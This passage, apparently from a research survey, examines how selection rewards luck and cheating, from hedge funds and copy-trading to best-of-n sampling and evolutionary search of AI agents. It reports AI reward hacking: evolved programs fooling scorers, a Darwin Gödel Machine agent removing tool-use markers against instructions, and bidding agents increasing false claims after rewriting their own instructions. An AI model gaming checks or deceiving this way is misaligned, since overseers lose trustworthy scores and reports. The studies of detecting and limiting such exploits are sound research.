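Misreporting is mainly a response to incentives, since managers change the figures to attract or keep investors. Selection also occurs when investors choose funds by their reported returns, but turning a small loss into a small gain will rarely lift a fund to the top of a ranking. The gap that Bollen and Pool found may therefore be evidence of rule-breaking, but it isn't evidence that rule-breakers win.

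### Fake returns can look safe

Bernard Madoff is a clearer case of a cheat who won. He ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, using new deposits to pay investors who withdrew their money, until it collapsed in 2008. Many invested through the Fairfield Sentry fund. According to Sherwood News, the fund reported gains in 198 of 215 months and a loss of only 0.64% in its worst month.

Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested with Bernard Madoff, reported fraudulent returns that put it above honest competitors. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* compared it with 41 other funds from July 1989 to February 2001. Fairfield Sentry would have ranked first by Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of its returns. It would have ranked third by low standard deviation alone.

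An investor who tried to avoid high-variance funds would therefore have been more likely to choose Madoff's. Someone who invents results has no reason to invent large swings, and many investors will pay for steady returns. Even managers who only delay reporting gains and losses make their funds look less volatile than they are. The insurance-selling fund that Foster and Young described also has a smooth record until it crashes, but it earns its early profits by taking real risks, whereas Madoff's profits were fictitious.

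This is strong evidence against treating cheating as a form of high variance, but it doesn't show that most faked records have smooth returns. Researchers can study only detected frauds, and investigators who look for unusually steady returns will tend to find steady frauds.

### Who gets copied on trading platforms

Copy-trading platforms make selection easier to observe, because each customer picks individual traders from a ranking. If a copied trader puts 1% of a portfolio into a share, 1% of the customer's money goes into it too. Customers can stop copying at any time.

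Apesteguia and colleagues collected public data from four platforms in May 2018, alongside their laboratory experiment.

| Platform | Ranked traders | Traders with at least one copier | Share of ranked traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| eToro | 193,701 | 2,417 | 1.25% |
| ZuluTrade | 36,416 | 460 | 1.26% |
| Tradeo | 4,686 | 53 | 1.13% |
| MetaTrader 4 | 3,376 | 294 | 8.71% |

Most traders with copiers had only a few, and on eToro about 60% had just one. The top 5% of traders with copiers had 61% of all copying relationships on ZuluTrade, where copying was least concentrated, and 93% on eToro. That 5% on eToro was about 120 people out of nearly 194,000 ranked traders, or roughly one in 1,600. Earlier calculations suggest that when selection is this strict, luck and risk-taking could easily decide who reaches the top, as long as copiers choose mainly by past returns.

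Returns seem to influence whom traders follow, but they are not the only influence. Apesteguia and colleagues report that Pan, Altshuler and Pentland studied eToro in 2012 and found that the most followed traders were often, but not always, the most successful. Users also tended to make trading strategies more volatile and markets overreact. The first result shows selection on outcomes. The second could come from selection, from people changing their strategies after watching others, or from both.

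Traders also earn money by being copied. In 2018, eToro offered popular traders up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them, and ZuluTrade paid a commission on the trades that copiers made. Both payments give traders an incentive to climb the rankings, and ZuluTrade's commission also gives them a reason to trade more often. Apesteguia and colleagues noted at the time that copied traders, unlike mutual funds, faced no regulations limiting their conduct.

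### How copied trades fare

The most detailed result comes from a 2014 study by Liu and colleagues, which Apesteguia and colleagues also summarize. Copied trades were more likely than ordinary trades to make a profit. But profitable copied trades gained less than other profitable trades, and losing copied trades typically lost more than other losing trades.

A trader with no skill can produce this pattern with a simple strategy. Suppose a price has no overall trend, and the trader closes every position once it has gained 1% or lost 9%. The trader will profit on 90% of trades, because the price is nine times as likely to reach the nearer limit first. One loss cancels nine gains, so the average profit is zero before costs. Yet about 12% of such traders will win their first 20 trades in a row.

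According to Apesteguia and colleagues, some copy-trading platforms let users rank traders by the percentage of their trades that made money. This measure counts a 1% gain and a 9% loss as one success and one failure, so it favors traders who take small profits and delay large losses, and can encourage users to copy them.

People often trade this way without trying to look good. The disposition effect is economists' term for the tendency to sell investments that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, a 2018 study of eToro by Pelster and Hoffmann found that traders with copiers were more likely to show this effect. This could help explain why copied trades won often but lost heavily when they failed.

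Pelster and Hoffmann's result has two possible explanations. Copiers may choose traders who are already reluctant to accept losses, because this habit produces an attractive share of winning trades. Or traders may become more reluctant once other people are watching and their income depends on keeping copiers. Comparing the same traders before and after they gained their first copiers would help separate the two explanations.

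## Experiments on choosing the best sample or training run

People who study fund managers rarely know which managers had skill, but machine-learning researchers can set a standard of true quality in advance, hide it from the selector and then check the selector's picks against it. They can also repeat the same choice thousands of times.

### Selecting against a known standard

In best-of-n, a program draws n answers from a language model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The method does not retrain the language model, so its only setting is n.

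Collecting enough human judgements to test whether a larger n gives better answers is too expensive for most researchers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

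As n grew, the winners' proxy scores kept rising, but their gold scores rose and then fell. The gold scores closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants for a given proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

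Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which strong selection picks answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers to favor length will also reward answers that are far too long. The winning answer then scores highly because of a flaw in the proxy, even though nothing steered the language model toward that flaw.

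The curve is smooth because it averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, which shows that the gold model was itself a stand-in for human judgement.

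Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and, for each proxy, found the n up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score. They also proved, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

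where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, stricter selection has nothing more to gain, so the right n depends on how much data the reward model learned from. More data helps slowly. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%.

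### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues asked which patterns are possible as n grows. They replace each proxy score by its percentile u among the model's usual answers, written as a number from 0 to 1. The highest of n percentiles averages n/(n + 1), so the best of 9 answers is on average at the 90th percentile and the best of 99 is at the 99th. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, best-of-n earns

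f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Raising n shifts weight toward the top percentiles, so the outcome depends more on how good those answers really are. Suppose the true reward at percentile u equals u up to the 95th percentile and 0 above it, because the 5% of answers that the proxy scores highest are worthless. Then f(n) is 0.45 for a single answer, 0.62 for the best of 4 and 0.07 for the best of 50. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak, here at n = 4, the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

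The paper's main theorem is that f(n) always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which of these happens depends on what a slightly higher proxy score means at the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Case | True reward as n grows | Among the lowest-scoring answers, a higher score means | Among the highest-scoring answers, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Keeps rising | Better answers | Better answers |
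| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Better answers | Worse answers |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Worse answers | Better answers |
| Immediate decline | Keeps falling | Worse answers | Worse answers |

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" doesn't imply that best-of-n must eventually do harm. If the proxy still ranks answers correctly at the very top, the true reward can keep rising however large n becomes.

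The theorem is also too broad, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose an answer is correct only if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance that best-of-n picks a correct answer is then about 40% for n = 1, 60% for n = 3, 1% for n = 50 and nearly 100% for n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r(u) changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a developer who has found one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

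Khalaf and colleagues also built a tuning method, HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which f(n) stops rising. It can tune soft best-of-n too, which picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to 0 makes every answer equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

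In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of answers. Once n reached about 50, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, small reward models trained on another model's preferences scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. In cases where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

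HedgeTune needs true scores for its sample, but a developer could get these once from an expensive judge and then use the cheap proxy. If the expensive judge also misses an exploit, tuning will not remove it.

### When more samples keep helping

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what best-of-n can guarantee when the developer knows only the reward model's typical error, ε, on the language model's usual answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

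C/n + ε√n

C is larger when good answers are rarer in the model's output. The term C/n shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The term ε√n grows, doubling when n quadruples, because more draws are also more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, again leaving out constants. But best-of-n matches the best possible method when no good answer is far rarer in the model's output than in the ideal output. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. If a model is right 10% of the time, keeping only its correct answers makes each of them exactly ten times as likely, so none is especially hard to find.

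Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, best-of-n gets worse as n grows. For any large n, they can construct a model and a flawed reward model for which the shortfall is at least about ε√n. In their experiments, the effect of selection depended heavily on the reward model. The table gives the change in a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with no selection. Each selection used up to 8,192 answers per question.

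| Reward model's size | Ordinary best-of-n | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and never picks answers below the cutoff. Its guaranteed performance does not worsen as n, the number of answers sampled, grows. With the weakest reward model, the method turned a loss into a small gain. With the two strongest, ordinary best-of-n did about as well. Many of the differences across all the tests were not statistically significant.

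Robot experiments had similar results. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A checker predicted the outcome of each proposal, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted mix of progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the checker, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects.

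Across 60 tasks, choosing from 75 proposals instead of taking one raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with faulty checkers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Faulty selection therefore helped on average, but it made results much worse on some tasks. When the task was handing over a soda and the predictions were noisy, the completion rate fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose to highlight such tasks because they showed a strong effect, and the soda rates come from only ten attempts each.

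Soft best-of-n improved safe completion by about 4 percentage points for two of the three kinds of checker error and by about 1 point for the third. The researchers tried four selection strengths and chose the best for each kind of error using the same tasks on which they measured the gain. Huang and colleagues also report results for their method's best setting. The winner's curse, which these methods are meant to reduce, can therefore inflate their measured benefit unless researchers test the chosen setting on new tasks.

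### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A selector can also stay close to what the reward model understands. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on a language model's ordinary answers to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it has seen, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The selector then ranks answers by

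reward − λ × prediction error

This penalty is a form of pessimism because it treats a high score for an unfamiliar answer as probably too high. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K questions and tested it on GSM8K and two other problem sets. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
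|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points below its peak by n = 512. On the two harder tests, the reward model was a poor guide, and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than giving the reward model any weight.

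In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. On another question, a short correct answer rose from 976th place to first. The long answer also didn't follow the required format, so the penalty may work partly by ranking answers lower when they don't follow instructions.

The method penalizes unfamiliar answers, so it penalizes original solutions along with strange mistakes. It suits tasks where good answers look alike, but is less suitable for finding something new.

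All these experiments draw candidates from a single model, so no candidate comes from a riskier source than the others. The results bear mainly on the claim about exploits and flawed scores and much less on the claim that selection favors erratic agents.

### Identical runs with different scores

Researchers measure the effect of luck by repeating a test or a training run while changing only the seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics problems. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

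The reported standard deviations between runs of the same model are 5 to 15 points. The upper figures are probably ranges, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed 9.1 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points can make a single run misleading. If scores follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, the best of 5 runs exceeds the model's mean score by 5.8 points on average, and the best of 20 by 9.3.

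The developers of several recent models reported improving on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by training it further. On AIME'24, the improvements were all within the range of scores that the original model got from different random seeds. One model's score also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests, which would cut a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6.

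The problem is older than reasoning models. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier warnings about evaluations that others can't reproduce, including one from Henderson and colleagues (2018). They also cite studies, including Agarwal and colleagues (2021), that found reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to be very sensitive to small changes such as the random seed.

Some tests give more stable scores. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates its own reasoning questions. Eight models each answered 20 different sets, and about 95% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between the models rather than from which set they received. Most models' scores changed little between sets. But the 95% figure also depends on how far apart the models are. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, noise of 4.6 points would still give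 a figure of about 95%, and that much noise could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

Repeated tests of one model show how much its score varies by chance, but measuring how much models differ between training runs requires repeating the training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that were identical except for the seed. Their scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the researchers tested. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, so runs can be alike in style and still differ in accuracy. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

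When the trained models differ in quality, keeping the top-scoring run can bring a real gain, but usually a smaller one than its lead in score. Suppose five training runs have true qualities with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each test adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top run will score about 2.6 points above the average run, but its true quality will be only about 0.5 points higher. If the developer averages 16 independent tests of each run, the top run's lead in score falls to 1.3 points and its lead in true quality rises to about 1.0.

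Even a real gain in the chosen model is weak evidence that the training method is better. If two methods are equally good, a researcher who compares the best of five runs of the new method with one run of the old method will still usually find an improvement.

### What researchers have not measured about the winner

A researcher could test the claims that risk-takers and rule-breakers win by selecting a checkpoint based on its score, retesting it many times, and comparing its variability and use of exploits with those of the checkpoints it beat. None of the studies described so far has done this. Chang, Zhang and Wu checked whether the selected checkpoint stayed more accurate on new questions, but not whether it was more erratic. The rule-breaking winners in the flight-delay study were programs written by agents, not checkpoints.

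Khattar and colleagues came closest to measuring an exploit rate for selected candidates. They counted the decisions in which the robot chose a movement that the checker had predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule. With noisy predictions of where objects were, this number rose from 95 when the robot had 5 proposals to 161 when it had 75. The selector considered only proposals that the checker predicted to be safe, so each of these movements was eligible only because the checker was wrong.

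The count leaves out moments when no proposal looked safe. These moments are rarer with more proposals, so part of the increase may come from the robot having more chances to act. The robot's model made varied proposals, and selection picked out the ones the checker misjudged, even though the model had not learned to fool it.

### Training for the best of k attempts

Developers can also train a model with later selection in mind. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

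pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training on this objective rewards a group of attempts based on the best one. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 work that similarly trains models for their performance after best-of-n selection.

Training on pass@k concentrates on tasks that the model rarely solves, and does little to make it more reliable on those it already solves fairly often. A small increase in p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. With k = 10, this factor is 6.3 for a task that the model solves 5% of the time, but only 0.02 for one that it solves half the time.

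Training for the best of several attempts also rewards variety. Suppose method A solves 60% of tasks, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which will work. A model trained for a single attempt should always use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. A model trained for the best of two attempts should choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. At least one of its two attempts then succeeds on 76% of tasks, but a single attempt succeeds on only 52%. For the best of ten, the model should choose A and B about equally often, which solves 99.9% of tasks in ten attempts and about 50% in one.

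So the developer has made the model less reliable on purpose. This works well if someone will draw several answers and can recognize a correct one, but a user who asks once gets a worse model than the simpler objective would have produced.

Flawed scoring makes the pass@k objective more dangerous. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly, but an exploit always passes the check. If the model uses the exploit in one attempt out of ten, its success rate is 10% when the developer scores single attempts and 65% under pass@10, which counts a success if any of ten attempts passes. Occasional cheating can therefore get most of the reward, while a reviewer who reads one attempt at random will usually see an honest failure.

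### When high variance is useful

High variance helps when only the best result counts, failures do little harm and the selector can recognize success. For example, two agents might each succeed on half of their attempts across a set of problems, one by solving the same half every time and the other by having a 50% chance on every attempt at every problem. After ten attempts at each problem, the first agent has still solved half of them, while the second has solved about 99.9%.

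By the same reasoning, the risky agents in the earlier example can be the better choice. A steady agent's scores averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a risky agent's averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Choosing a risky agent was a mistake in that example because all the variation was luck that would not last. Now suppose that each score is the true quality of a finished program, and the developer keeps the program, not the agent. The best of 100 programs has an average quality of 3.5 if the steady agent writes them and 7.5 if the risky agent does. Even when each agent writes only two programs, the risky agent's best is better on average.

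In the clearest case, a mathematician needs one proof of a theorem and can ignore 999 failed attempts if a proof-checking program accepts the thousandth. A strange method does not affect the check, and the proof remains valid even if the agent could never find it again. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because otherwise the agent could prove an easier theorem.

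Less reliable checks limit this advantage on hard problems, where wrong answers, like exploits, can make up much of what passes. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a checker can pass only about one failed attempt in 100,000 to keep wrong answers to about 1% of those accepted. Drawing more attempts doesn't lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

The robot experiments illustrate how much selection depends on an accurate checker. On a task that involved placing a frying pan, safe completion reached 100% with a perfect checker but stayed near zero when the checker had noisy information about object positions. Across all 60 tasks, selecting from 75 proposals cut safety violations from 10.3% of attempts to 4.5% with a perfect checker, but only to 9.1% with faulty checkers.

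The robot could also discard a bad proposal before moving, so a failure wasted only computing time. An agent trading in a live market has already spent the money by the time anyone can see that an attempt failed.

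## Experiments with evolving populations of AI agents

In evolutionary search, most new candidates are altered copies of earlier winners, so an exploit that turns up once can spread to most of the population within a few rounds. Best-of-n instead generates every candidate from scratch, so an exploit used in one attempt in 1,000 has to turn up again each time.

### One round of evolutionary search

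In a typical round, the system picks a parent program from a database, favoring those with high scores, and prompts a language model to improve its code (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*). An evaluator scores the changed program, which then joins the database and can become a parent. A search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

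Selection in such a search can be very strict. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, divides its programs into five groups called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population. Under its official settings, an island holds at most five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top 20% by score. On a full island, the top 20% is one program, so it is the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. The system also occasionally copies leading programs to neighboring islands.

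When programs are selected by score and copied, an exploit spreads more easily than luck because copies can inherit it. Suppose a search starts with 100 programs and replaces them each round with two copies of every program in the top half. An average program that gets the top score by luck leaves two copies. Each copy takes a new test and has a 50% chance of reaching the top half, so the expected number of descendants stays at two. If one program instead has an exploit that beats all honest work, and its copies keep the exploit, the number of programs with it doubles every round. There are 64 after six rounds, and they fill the population after seven.

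This difference is less clear in real searches. If the system never retests a lucky program, it may keep choosing that program as a parent because of its old score. Children tested on the same questions can also inherit whatever helped the parent on them. An exploit, meanwhile, can disappear if the language model happens to edit it out.

### A market that selects instructions

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market to isolate selection. Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions, and none knew the payment rule. In each of 25 rounds, they all answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

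Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit for each token, the word fragments a model writes in. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation". The model doing the rewriting didn't know the payment rules either.

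To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. The average starting agent was right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so it lost over 200 units a round in either market.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. They ran each condition ten times, and the table shows the averages.

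| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

By the end, agents in the market with fines had instructions to work step by step and double-check their calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, the instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Language models do long arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents.

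In the neutral condition, where instructions were rewritten without selection, accuracy drifted up to 67%, perhaps because rewritten instructions tend to be more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that selection may not explain the whole rise to 94% in the market with fines. However, that market replaced far fewer agents than the neutral condition did, so rewriting had less chance to raise its accuracy.

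Luck could easily influence which agents became parents. A newcomer that got its first problem right had an average profit of 100 per round, the maximum in the market with fines. It ranked above an agent with 19 right answers out of 20, which averaged 75. Accuracy still rose, because a lucky newcomer's copies had to solve new problems, while a careful agent's copies inherited its careful instructions.

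In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end of the run descended from a single founder, so 20 similar survivors don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence that their approach works. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

They say the fall in accuracy looks somewhat like reward hacking, but they don't classify it that way. They specified no reward function, and the agents neither knew the payment rule nor got any feedback, so no individual agent was exploiting anything. This reason is not fully convincing, because a program in an evolutionary search doesn't know its score either, and people still call some of those programs reward hacks. A better reason is that the agents broke no rule, since the market was designed to pay for wrong answers too.

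The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether selection favors cheats, and it doesn't test whether selection favors high-variance agents. The researchers didn't deliberately make some agents riskier than others or compare how much winners' and losers' results varied. Removing bankrupt agents might even favor steady ones, as in the earlier calculation about going broke. The experiment also used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot, so it can't show how quickly such changes would happen elsewhere.

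### Exploits in real searches

Evolutionary search produced exploits long before it used language models to write the changes. In 2020, Joel Lehman and colleagues published researchers' anecdotes about digital evolution, including cases of evolved agents exploiting loopholes in their evaluation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a more recent case, a search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Some of the evolved prompts were so strange that they also caused the scoring model to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the search then favored those prompts.

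Reward hacking also occurs in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with the system over three months. The researchers call reward hacking a frequent failure but give no rate. One user described a program that created its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

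AlphaEvolve can't edit the function that scores its programs, so a program can cheat only by returning output that the function scores wrongly. A separate AI agent checked each experiment's setup for known loopholes, but reward hacks remained common. Users also had trouble recognizing luck, and one couldn't tell whether a good result was "a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Even so, participants published several papers on what they found.

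The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents instead of programs for a single task. It keeps the agents it generates in an archive, which forms a growing tree of descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports a test that aimed to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they hadn't. The scoring relied on special markers that the agent logged whenever it used a tool. One descendant removed the markers, against instructions, and scored highly because the check no longer worked. Another made some progress on the problem without cheating. Exploits were more common when the scoring functions were not hidden.

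*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes running the same system on tasks that involve fixing security flaws. The system repeatedly produced agents whose code contained assumptions about the test tasks, which can make them fail on new tasks. For example, one agent treated every flaw as the same kind of memory-reading error.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) give more precise frequencies in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They examined 600 search runs of up to 200 rounds each, across five tasks and three search methods, and checked whether the highest-scoring program in each run had really done the task.

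| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs in which the best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule that placed 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | A plan that misstated its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
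| Two geometry problems | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 for each |

Only three of the 120 runs had scheduling exploits, but these outscored honest programs, in one case by a factor of about five. A developer who kept the best of 40 runs, drawn at random from the 120, would have chosen an exploit about 71% of the time. An exploit could also spread widely within a run. In the worst case, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates shared their score. Such spread is expected from the earlier calculation about inherited exploits.

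When Oved and colleagues reran the broadcast plans that had misstated their cost, the reported costs were wrong again. The errors showed up only in a comparison with the real network's prices. Exploits can depend on the model that writes the programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them instead of GPT-5 mini, none of the 118 winning schedules the researchers checked left out transactions, but three winning broadcast plans still misstated their cost.

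A developer could avoid inherited exploits by sampling every program independently, and this may reduce performance only slightly. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, evolution with GPT-5 mini beat independent sampling with the same computing budget by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution's average advantage was 30%.

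Limiting what the language model can change also helps prevent exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one case, a program had to share work evenly among the "experts" (specialized parts) of a large model. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight.

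Exploits and luck can affect the same search. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should drop from its working memory. The evaluator accepted one evolved program that did nothing useful, because it didn't check how much the program kept. In a later search, a program using another exploit ranked first, and the system discarded a legitimate program that had been leading. The researchers reported the legitimate program instead, but with only one run they couldn't rule out that its success came from "a lucky lineage".

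### Barring suspected cheats from becoming parents

Ishibashi and colleagues built a search system called Vesper to stop exploits from spreading. After the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't let a program flagged as an exploit become a parent, whatever its score.

They tested this on fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Without the check, searches with the stronger of two models returned scores above 10 billion. The researchers then excluded all scores above 3 to find the best valid result. In some conditions, agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

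| Model | Database available | Share of programs flagged | Best score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The check clearly prevented absurd winners, but it didn't improve the best genuine solution. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it helped with the stronger model, but their valid scores were equal with and without the check in one condition and slightly lower with it in the other. Checking also used part of the computing budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. With two runs per condition, the small differences in score could easily be luck.

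Excluding impossible scores worked well here because the exploits were so extreme. An exploit that added 0.001 to a score would have passed that filter, and only a person or program that read the code could have caught it. The experiment didn't test how many such small exploits the second agent misses.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. Their results support this, but they compared only two models on one task. How often exploits occur also depends on how programs are scored. In the study by Oved and colleagues, circle packing was one of the two geometry problems whose scorers checked the programs' output, and none of the 120 circle-packing runs ended with an exploit.

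### Agents that rewrote their own instructions

A population can also change because its members adapt. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based on the bidders' public statements. Another copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private descriptions, counted false claims.

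After one bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened, including its rival's moves, and rewrote its own instructions. The table gives averages for the six models when their original instructions didn't mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns in the conversation that contained deception | 48% | 63% |

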